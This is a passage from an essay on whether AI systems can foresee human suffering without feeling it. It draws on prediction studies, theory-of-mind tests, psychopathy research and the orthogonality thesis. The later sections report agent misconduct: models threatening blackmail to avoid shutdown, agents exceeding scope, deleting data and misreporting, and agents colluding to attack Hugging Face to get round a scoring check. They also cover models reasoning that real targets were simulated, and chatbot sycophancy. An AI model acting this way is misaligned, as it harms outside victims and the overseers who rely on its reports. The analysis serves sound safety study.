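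Researchers can also train a model directly on human choices. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues made a system called Centaur by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). After this training, its predictions for studies it had never seen were 26 per cent closer to the distribution of people's answers than before. Both teams improved their model's predictions by adding records of what people had said and done, without trying to give the model anything like an emotion.

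### Averages and individuals

Most of these results concern averages, but the parents are two particular people. An average can be right even when every individual prediction is wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

GPT-4 has had trouble even with differences between groups. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used it to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the *interactions*, where the effect depends on something else. If a blunt notice annoys people, that is a main effect, and there is an interaction if it devastates people who have just lost a child but only annoys everyone else. The clinic's agent most needs to get that interaction right.

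Predictions about one person improve when the model has information about that person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a 2026 study of reactions on social media, describes earlier work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a model answer a long social survey as each of them would. People don't answer such a survey exactly the same way twice, so the researchers had the participants take it again two weeks later. The model matched the participants' original answers 85 per cent as well as the participants themselves did. If someone repeated 80 per cent of her answers, the model would match about 68 per cent. The survey mostly asked about facts and opinions, though, and a billing agent has no two-hour interview with the parents to work from.

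People make similar errors, as the couples did when they tried to predict each other's opinions. The models' errors can still do harm, but misjudging an individual isn't in itself evidence that a predictor lacks feelings.

Accuracy also drops for some groups. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78 per cent of published field experiments, but did worse on studies about gender and on those outside the West. Schlegel and colleagues point out that their tests came from Australia and Switzerland, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can predict how a family in Lagos or Osaka would react to the same event. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, cite studies in which models given identical scenarios attributed sadness or joy more often to women and more aggressive emotions to men. A model that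 learned this from human writing has learned a human stereotype, and reading more of the same writing would not correct it.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Predicting a reaction often requires tracking what the other person knows. The parents, for instance, don't know that software sent the notice automatically. They will probably assume that someone at the clinic looked at their account and decided to send it, which is much worse. An agent that predicted their reaction from its own knowledge would underestimate their anger.

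Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel *theory of mind*. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models predict and judge people's actions as well as they infer what those people know. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models answer three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see through the can, so the correct answers are no, pay and yes. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question.

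| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always gave the right answer about what Mary knew, but it wrongly predicted her next action more than a third of the time. In its wrong answers, it assumed Mary knew something that only the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox and doesn't know there is a venomous snake inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would want to stay safe, and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control.

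The last column is harder to interpret because a model that calls the purchase unreasonable may only mean that buying mouldy food is a bad idea. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity, and the drop there is large enough to be evidence by itself.

The models already had much of the ability they seemed to lack. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about what Mary knew back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting her next action rose from 67 to 97 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose from 50 to 83. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, and it did not help one model at all. The agents in the previous section had a similar problem, since they could name a danger when asked but then failed to avoid it.

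Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for ways to help three small open models use what a character knows to predict and judge the character's behaviour. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 99 per cent on what the character knew but 29 per cent on what the character would do. A reminder raised the second score to 63 per cent. Solved examples raised it to 66 per cent but lowered the model's score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26 to 14 per cent.

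*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real counselling and persuasion conversations. Most scored at least 80 per cent when they read a conversation and identified what a speaker believed, wanted or felt. In a second task, the models saw only a description of the speaker's state of mind and had to choose which of four continuations fitted it. Most scored around chance (25 per cent) or below. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83 per cent. A specialist answered all 20 items in a sample correctly.

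Yadav and colleagues hid the conversation from the models because a model can often pick the right continuation just by matching the topic. The models did better as they were shown more of the conversation, and in practice nobody forecasts a conversation without having seen any of it. The most telling result may be that weaker models improved by up to 76 percentage points when they could use Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. They could follow the steps from a state of mind to a reaction but did not take those steps on their own.

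*EnactToM* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require acting on what others know. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63 per cent of the questions about mental states correctly but completed only 7 per cent of the tasks. Bad planning can also cause an agent to fail a hard task, so the gap between what the model knows about others and what it can use is probably smaller than the difference between these scores. Models also don't always do better on the questions than on the tasks. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and completed 39 per cent of the tasks. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and much of the SimpleToM gap may well have gone.

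### Users in distress

All of this evidence comes from written cases and experiments, not from people who confide in chatbots in their daily lives. Ifländer and colleagues bring together research on what happens to those people, as part of their argument that AI safety has neglected emotional harm. They use the term *affective safety* for the risks that exist only because people have emotions.

Moore and colleagues analysed more than 391,000 messages from chatbot conversations with people who had come to some harm. Over 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were *sycophantic*, meaning that they agreed with or flattered the user regardless of the facts. The chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. Where users had violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged or assisted violence in a third of the conversations. Moore and colleagues chose these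 users because they had been harmed, so we can't infer from the figures how often chatbots behave like this with other users.

Other studies in the paper concern emotional dependency on chatbots. Some vulnerable users become dependent, and researchers have linked this dependency to self-harm, though people who are already in trouble may also be the most likely to become dependent. In one set of experiments, users of a companion app said they felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend. When the company behind the companion app Replika changed the app's behavior, users mourned the old version as though they had lost someone. Earlier research found that some users felt responsible for looking after the chatbot.

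These failures mostly involved harm that develops over weeks, rather than wrong predictions of how a user would feel in the next minute. A flattering reply usually pleases the person who gets it, and training had favoured such replies because human raters liked them. Ifländer and colleagues argue that each message in these conversations may look harmless because the damage accumulates, so raters who judge one reply at a time never see it. Cheng and colleagues, whose work they cite, found that people who talked to a sycophantic system became surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up with the other person. Predicting that effect requires a forecast about someone outside the conversation.

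Neither Alfonso's test nor SimpleToM measures this kind of prediction. A suitable test might give a model the first week of a user's conversations and ask how the user will be doing two months later. Scoring it would be hard because people do not always recognise how a system has affected them, as Ifländer and colleagues note, so asking them at the time may give the wrong answer.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle whether a system feels

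A system that learned from human reports can predict reactions about as well as people can, and sometimes better, for familiar events described in words and for the average reaction of a large group. No language model has had a bad supervisor or lost a child, so a system evidently does not need to have lived through an event to predict how people will react to it, though it may need other things. The evidence is much thinner for predicting the reactions of one particular person or of people from cultures with less writing in the training data, and for predicting effects that build up over months.

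Test scores can't establish that the models predict feelings without having any. Suppose that one system answers "relief" because it has learned that people are relieved when something unpleasant ends, and that another has an internal state that responds to Alfonso's news much as a person's emotions would, and bases its answer on that state. Both answers are correct. Training favours whatever produces the right answer, and the score does not record how the system arrived at it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) makes a similar complaint about Centaur, which he regards as a model of behaviour "sans cognition". He argues that Centaur's success at predicting people's choices does not make it a theory of the minds that made them.

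Asking a system about its own emotions doesn't help much either. Some researchers have given models a questionnaire in which people describe their emotional lives, but *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* objects that the questionnaire's statements presuppose experience and a stable self. In any case, a model trained on human writing would produce human-sounding answers.

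The models' mistakes are no better evidence that they lack feeling. GPT-4o got the snake case wrong because it failed to track what the neighbour knew. Adding a line of text that reminded it of its own earlier answer corrected many errors of this kind, though the line supplied only information, not feeling.

Stewart and Véliz both deny that language models feel anything. If they are right, GPT-4 felt nothing when it forecast the results of an experiment on human emotions as well as 119 experts did. That is a problem for people who think that prediction requires feeling. They could defend the claim by supposing that language models do feel, and that this is why the models score so well.

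## Can someone foresee suffering and not care?

Psychopathy is usually cited as evidence that people can foresee suffering without being moved by it. People with psychopathy respond weakly to others' distress, but their reasoning is largely intact. If they foresee suffering as well as other people do and cause it anyway, then accurate foresight doesn't require affective empathy and isn't enough to make a person safe. If they foresee it poorly, their lack of empathy might be the reason.

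### How clinicians identify psychopathy

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as superficially charming people who lied, formed no lasting attachments and felt little guilt or anxiety. The summary of his list quoted in *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* also includes failing to learn from punishment, failing to plan ahead and having little insight into the impact of one's own behaviour. So the patients Cleckley described lacked some foresight as well as guilt.

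Most researchers now use the *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991, to assess psychopathy. An assessor interviews the person, reads their medical and legal records, and scores each of 20 characteristics 0, 1 or 2. Hare counts a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. Some of the characteristics concern feelings and dealings with other people, such as shallow emotion, lack of remorse and glib charm. The rest concern how the person lives, including impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and living off others. About 1 per cent of people have psychopathy, according to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*. The American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, does not list it as a separate diagnosis, as *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes.

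A total score can hide differences between people, since a cold schemer and a reckless bully may both reach 30. Empathy is also hard to measure. *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* describes the philosopher Heidi Maibom's objection that researchers rely heavily on self-reports, which is a particular problem with people who often lie. But some evidence doesn't rely on self-reports. *Dissecting empathy* cites findings that people with psychopathy have weaker physiological responses to others' distress.

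### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Children as young as three know that some rules depend on whoever is in charge. They say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but pulling someone's hair is wrong even then. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that a small sample of psychiatric hospital patients with psychopathy did not reliably make this distinction. He thought their lack of empathy explained this, because someone unmoved by a victim's pain has no special reason to treat hitting a person differently from breaking a dress code.

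Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, though, that the patients' mistakes were odd. If they saw every rule as a convention, they should have said that hitting was fine once someone in authority allowed it. Instead, they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission. Blair suspected they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that exactly half were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked which ones, so nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence predicted it strongly. Levy notes that prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse.

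Levy doubts that the prisoners who did well had moral knowledge. Blair had asked the patients for their own opinions, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked what ordinary people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning them herself. Levy may be right, but his objection makes the result more relevant to foresight. Someone who can tell which acts other people will find deeply wrong can predict a good deal of their anger, and the prisoners' overall level of psychopathy did not stop them from identifying such acts.

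The best-known evidence that psychopaths understand morality is *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). The study compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands responded to 21 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Others involved physical contact, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to harm someone at a distance, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

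The title overstates this result. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and their average checklist score was 27, below Hare's threshold. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", which is about what someone would choose, not directly about what is right.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of dilemmas and moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants in 27 samples. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be lower than 0.14. The analysis did not cover tasks like Blair's. It also counted willingness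 to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a moral deficit, which many philosophers would dispute.

Marshall and colleagues found a larger correlation (−0.26) between psychopathy scores and concern about harm on questionnaires about what people consider when they judge an act. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to give harm less importance, but someone can do that and still know that harm will happen.

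Judgments of accidents may show this more directly. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms more leniently than other offenders did. If a woman serves a friend soup without knowing it is poisoned, her intentions are innocent, so only the friend's injury counts against what she did. The psychopathic offenders read about the injury but seem to have given it less weight, which in the clinic formula means including the outcome but setting H too low.

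### What psychopaths overlook unless somebody asks

Most studies find that people with psychopathy can work out other people's perspectives, as Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) acknowledge in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*. Their experiment tested whether prisoners did this when they had no need to. The prisoners saw a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, and had to say how many dots they could see or how many the figure could see. Suppose a prisoner sees two dots, but the figure has its back to one of them. Most people asked how many dots they themselves see are slower to say "two" in this case, because they take in the figure's view without meaning to.

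The figure's view slowed the psychopathic prisoners less, but they answered accurately when asked what the figure could see. Baskin-Sommers explained this in Medical Xpress (2018) by saying that psychopaths consider other people's thoughts only when it helps them achieve a specific goal.

Counting dots is very different from foreseeing grief, and psychologists disagree about what the task measures. Replacing the figure with an arrow can slow people down in a similar way, so the effect may partly reflect where a viewer's attention goes.

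Brain imaging has produced a similar result for feelings. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people short films of hands touching in emotional ways. The participants also experienced similar touches themselves. While watching the films, the offenders had less activity than the others in the brain regions that respond to such touches. The difference shrank markedly when the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the films. Stewart cites brain scans as evidence that psychopaths only simulate empathy, and says they cannot really understand other people's suffering. Meffert's results suggest that at least some psychopaths have a capacity for empathy that they don't normally use.

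That conclusion is uncertain. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners while they looked at pictures of injuries and imagined the injury happening to themselves or to somebody else. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores responded fairly typically when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. The study was much larger than Meffert's, and its instructions were different, since imagining that someone is in pain is not quite the same as trying to feel it with them.

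People with psychopathic traits may be especially poor at predicting fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people with more of these traits were worse at saying how a frightening remark would make them feel. They may also have been worse at saying how it would make someone else feel, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. They found it more acceptable to make such remarks, partly because of their poor grasp of their own fear. Simulation theory would predict these results, because someone who is seldom frightened has a poor model of a frightened person. The samples were ordinary people, not offenders, but the study is still some of the best evidence that lacking a feeling can make someone worse at predicting it.

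Poor learning from punishment could also damage foresight, because people learn the effects of their actions partly from what happens to them afterwards. In 1987 Joseph Newman and colleagues gave prisoners a card game in which the chance of losing rose by ten percentage points with every ten cards. Psychopathic prisoners played longer and lost more money than the other prisoners. But when the game showed a running record of the results and made players wait five seconds before the next card, they stopped about as early as the others. Evidently they could use the information once something interrupted them.

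Later results are mixed. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) found no difference in overall performance between students with more and fewer psychopathic traits. Those with more traits only had a lower learning rate for one kind of feedback when money was at stake. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* found that violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies hesitated less after unpleasant cues, but that the offenders as a group hesitated about as much as other people.

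Suppose the clinic has a manager with psychopathy. If a colleague asked him how the parents would take a final notice, he could probably say. He is less likely than other managers to ask himself that question while clearing a list of unpaid accounts. This fits de Sousa's idea that emotion picks out what deserves attention. However, the experiments with the dots, the films and the card game all suggest that a prompt or a pause can partly replace emotion in directing attention. None of them tested whether a manager who has just described the parents' distress would then hold back the notice.

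### Moral concern in autism

Autism is a useful comparison with psychopathy because autistic people often find it hard to tell what somebody else is thinking. In *Dissecting empathy*, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues tested 110 adults from the general population. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports that those with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but took their perspective normally, while those with more autistic traits had more trouble with perspective-taking but shared feelings normally. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones, Happé and colleagues found a similar contrast between boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys.

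In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used the example of autism to argue that moral concern doesn't depend on empathy. Many autistic people find others puzzling but still care a great deal about treating them rightly, and some work out explicitly what fairness requires. Kennett saw this as support for Kant. She thought psychopaths go wrong mainly because reasons don't move them, rather than because they lack empathy.

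Kennett treats difficulty in reading others as a general lack of empathy, but Lockwood's results suggest that this is a mistake. If autistic people share others' distress once they know about it, their moral concern may come from feeling after all. Another philosopher, Victoria McGeer, made the related objection that autistic people's devotion to rules and order has its own emotional source. So autism is good evidence that someone can care without being quick to predict what others feel, but it doesn't show that anyone can care without affect.

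The two conditions also differ less clearly than these studies suggest. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brain responses to others can be fairly normal when the instructions encourage empathy, and less so when they don't. The psychopathic offenders showed much the same pattern.

### Prediction without sympathy

Some writers on AI have also concluded that foresight is possible without caring. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, and a final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, an AI far more intelligent than people, whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, turns everything, including people,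 into paperclips.

In his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepted something like simulation theory for humans, who can predict one another this way because their brains are built alike. He thought human sympathy grew out of this ability. He argued that a machine with a different design could predict people as it predicts the weather, by building a model of them. A paperclip maximiser might have an excellent model of a person in pain, but nothing would connect that model to its own goals or make the pain bad for it.

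Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) responded to the common claim that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Bensinger agreed that it would know. But its actions would depend on the goals its makers gave it, and knowing that they had wanted something else would not by itself change those goals. He thought programmers would have to get the machine to value what they meant, which is harder than getting it to understand.

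Language models have made part of this easier, because they already understand fairly well what people mean, and developers can reward answers that fit that meaning. They also illustrate how the ability to foresee suffering is separate from caring about it. Training on text teaches a model how a grieving parent might respond to many kinds of letter. Further training can build on that same knowledge to make the model better at comforting the parent or at extracting money from her.

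### Would full understanding bring concern with it?

Some philosophers doubt that a very intelligent being could understand morality and stay indifferent to it. Dung examines two versions of this view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if a machine surpasses people at every kind of reasoning, it should surpass them at moral reasoning too. People can ask whether their goals make sense, so the machine should also be able to ask this, and to see that making paperclips isn't a worthwhile goal. Peter Railton thinks that sensitivity to the ethical features of a situation may develop together with sensitivity to its other features, so that a system without ethical sensitivity would be impaired in other ways. He cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence.

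Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not reasoning. A machine could write the best ethics papers and have no motive to follow them. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no reason to, since a machine that wants paperclips would probably end up with fewer of them if it gave up that goal. Dung suggests that a machine's goal may be more like people's most basic drives, such as hunger, than like the goals they revise.

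His answer is effective against the claim that a superintelligence *must* be good. It is less effective against Railton, who is describing what tends to develop, and Dung grants that Railton's view is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom states it. The evidence from psychopathy gives Railton modest support at best. The offenders overlooked things that other people noticed, but the differences were often small and sometimes disappeared after a prompt. Nobody knows whether their indifference caused the oversights or one underlying problem caused both.

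The other version, from Olle Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it (*moral internalism*). In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung notes that people who accept one of these views are less likely to accept the other.

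Dung thinks these three claims offer no safety even if they are all true. Internalists accept that someone might say "killing is wrong", give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it, but they say this person isn't making a genuine moral judgement. If a machine calls killing wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies that it was not sincere, but this does not prevent the killing. Saying that an agent without concern does not "fully understand" suffering offers no safety either, since its predictions may be just as accurate.

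Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers choose the reward, and the system can become very good at earning it even when the reward is silly. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points and ignore the rest of the game. He leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide-ranging competence of a superintelligence, and whether the argument extends to systems that learn in other ways.

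### Is a language model a psychopath?

Stewart quotes Lo and Ross (2024), who also make this comparison and call a language model "inherently sociopathic" next to a typical human. The checklist lets readers go through the comparison feature by feature.

| Feature of psychopathy | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Glib charm | Flattery, which training has rewarded |
| Lying and manipulation | Sometimes, as with the worker who solved the CAPTCHA |
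| Shallow emotion, lack of remorse | Unknown, since a model can write an apology whatever it feels |
| Inflated self-worth, living off others | None that is clear |
| Impulsiveness, craving for excitement | Some hasty actions, but no known boredom to relieve |
| Early behaviour problems, criminal record | None |

The checklist features that apply best to a model concern what it says to people. An assessor would struggle to score the others, because the checklist rates a person's conduct over many years. The same model can act gently under one set of instructions and ruthlessly under another, so it may have no settled character to rate.

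Models that could name a danger when asked, but failed to avoid it during a task, resemble the prisoners who took the figure's view only when the question required it. The errors were different, though. When GPT-4o predicted that Emily's neighbour would avoid a snake he knew nothing about, its own knowledge affected its prediction of someone else's behaviour. The psychopathic prisoners' own view affected their judgments of what the figure saw about as much as anyone's did. They differed from other people because the figure's view had less effect on their judgments of what they saw themselves.

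Comparing a language model to a psychopath is most misleading about motive. A psychopath cares about his own life. He enjoys money, dislikes prison, and exploits people for his own benefit. If a language model feels nothing, it is closer to Chalmers's Vulcans than to Hare's patients, and has no such selfish desires to restrain. It could still do as much damage as a psychopath if its training or instructions gave it a harmful goal. If the clinic decided its billing agent was a psychopath and replaced it without changing the instructions, the new agent would probably send the parents the same letter.

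## When AI agents do harm, had they failed to foresee it?

The clinic's billing agent is imaginary, but real agents have broken into companies' computers and, in staged tests, have chosen blackmail. Most of them wrote out their reasoning as they worked, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. Investigators can search this text for what the agent expected before it acted, which the parents could not learn from the letter alone.

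### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known staged test is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it, and that he is having an affair. Anthropic had already tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4, which often threatened to expose the affair, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. VentureBeat reported that the rate of blackmail in the larger study reached 96 per cent.

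Poor foresight probably doesn't explain the harm. A threat to expose an affair works only if the man fears exposure, so a model that makes the threat is relying on a prediction of his feelings. Some models also wrote that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead with it, though the published examples don't show how often this happened.

The remaining possible failures are in weighing and caring. The model may have underestimated the harm to the executive, or the harm may have counted for little in its choice. The clinic formula multiplies λ (concern) by H (estimated harm), so halving either one has the same effect on the agent's behavior.

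The test was also contrived. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had deliberately limited the models' choices, and that leading models normally refuse harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that its later models seldom or never choose blackmail in this scenario. But the scenario is now famous, so a model may recognise it and behave better there than elsewhere.

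### Destruction by mistake

Some agents do harm that they did not expect. In July 2025, a man asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. The agent did not foresee the loss because it wrongly believed the folder existed. Checking for the folder would have saved the files, whether or not the agent dreaded losing them.

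The same month, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which was a plain error of prediction. The deletion is harder to classify because following Lemkin's clear instruction would have prevented it. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of panic in a model trained on human writing.

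### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skill by asking each agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

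The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it and fail them for cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put that check in place. METR analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 aimed to get information about the scoring program or access to it. So they were largely trying to get round a check that did not exist. If they had predicted the scoring correctly, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated on the test.

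The agents correctly identified what they were allowed to do. One wrote that the user had authorised only the practice target, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen access. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

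An agent can know that an act is forbidden without foreseeing what it will do to people. The passages that METR quotes are mostly about scope and permission, with little about the engineers who would have to repair the damage or the customers whose data might be exposed. METR was looking for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended, so it may have missed predictions about the victims.

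In one case, the thought of a particular person did make a difference. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the other agents whether they objected. One vetoed the email as unwanted contact and an attempt to manipulate somebody, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack.

The agents also showed something like concern for one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information that could help only the others, and called this altruistic. One wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining chances, then argued that the benefit to the others was worth more. They may have been imitating how people write about teamwork. Even so, many of these agents cared, in the sense used here, about their peers and hardly at all about Hugging Face, so a general lack of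 concern for others does not describe them well.

These findings are provisional. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents read much of them, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. It did not have time to check the agents' classification of motives in detail, and it looked for awareness of wrongdoing in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI removed some details before publication, though METR says none of the unexplained cuts affected its conclusions.

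### Deciding that the target is not real

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

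Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that its surroundings were staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The year was correct, but presumably later than most of the model's training text. Fifteen real systems ran the program. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had not known existed, and the model used login details from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

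Mythos 5 had therefore predicted the kind of harm correctly, but not who would suffer it, and it had talked itself out of believing that anyone would. In July, Anthropic accepted that the models had largely believed they were in a simulation, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' aims. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw, to test whether the models would act differently.

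| Model | Did it think the target was real? | What it did | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise | Kept attacking | Attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that the target was simulated | Kept attacking | Kept attacking despite clearer signs of reality, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
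| Internal research model | No at first, then yes | Stopped once it realised | Kept attacking in most reruns |

The reruns suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief was not what mainly determined its actions. The clinic formula can express this with one more quantity, *q*, the probability that the target is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uploading the program is worth 100 to the task and would do 1,000 of harm on the real internet. The score for uploading is then:

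100 − *q* × λ × 1,000

Doing nothing scores zero. An agent with λ at 1 should hold back once *q* exceeds 10 per cent. An agent that goes ahead at 90 per cent and holds back only at 100 per cent must have a λ between 0.10 and about 0.11. Mythos 5 behaved somewhat like this second agent. Clearer signs that the situation was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. With λ at zero, even unambiguous evidence would not have stopped it, so the harm seems to have counted for something. Either it counted for much less than it should have, or the model greatly underestimated how bad the harm would be.

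Anthropic also found that the task had affected how Mythos 5 read the evidence. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same computer outputs without the history of the run, those copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The model therefore had enough information and was able to interpret it. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. People do the same when they want to drive home and decide they are sober enough. A prediction can therefore fail because the predictor cares too little about the harm to look at the evidence fairly, and more information alone won't fix that.

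A defender of emotion could cite this case as evidence. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account, and Anthropic thinks a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. De Sousa would say that unease makes a person stop and look again. But clues about authorisation often stopped Opus 4.7, and Anthropic found that extra training in good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic's account does not suggest that this training worked by giving the model anything like unease, though it does not rule that out.

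Later models do better but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world.

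### Manipulating people who might be fictional

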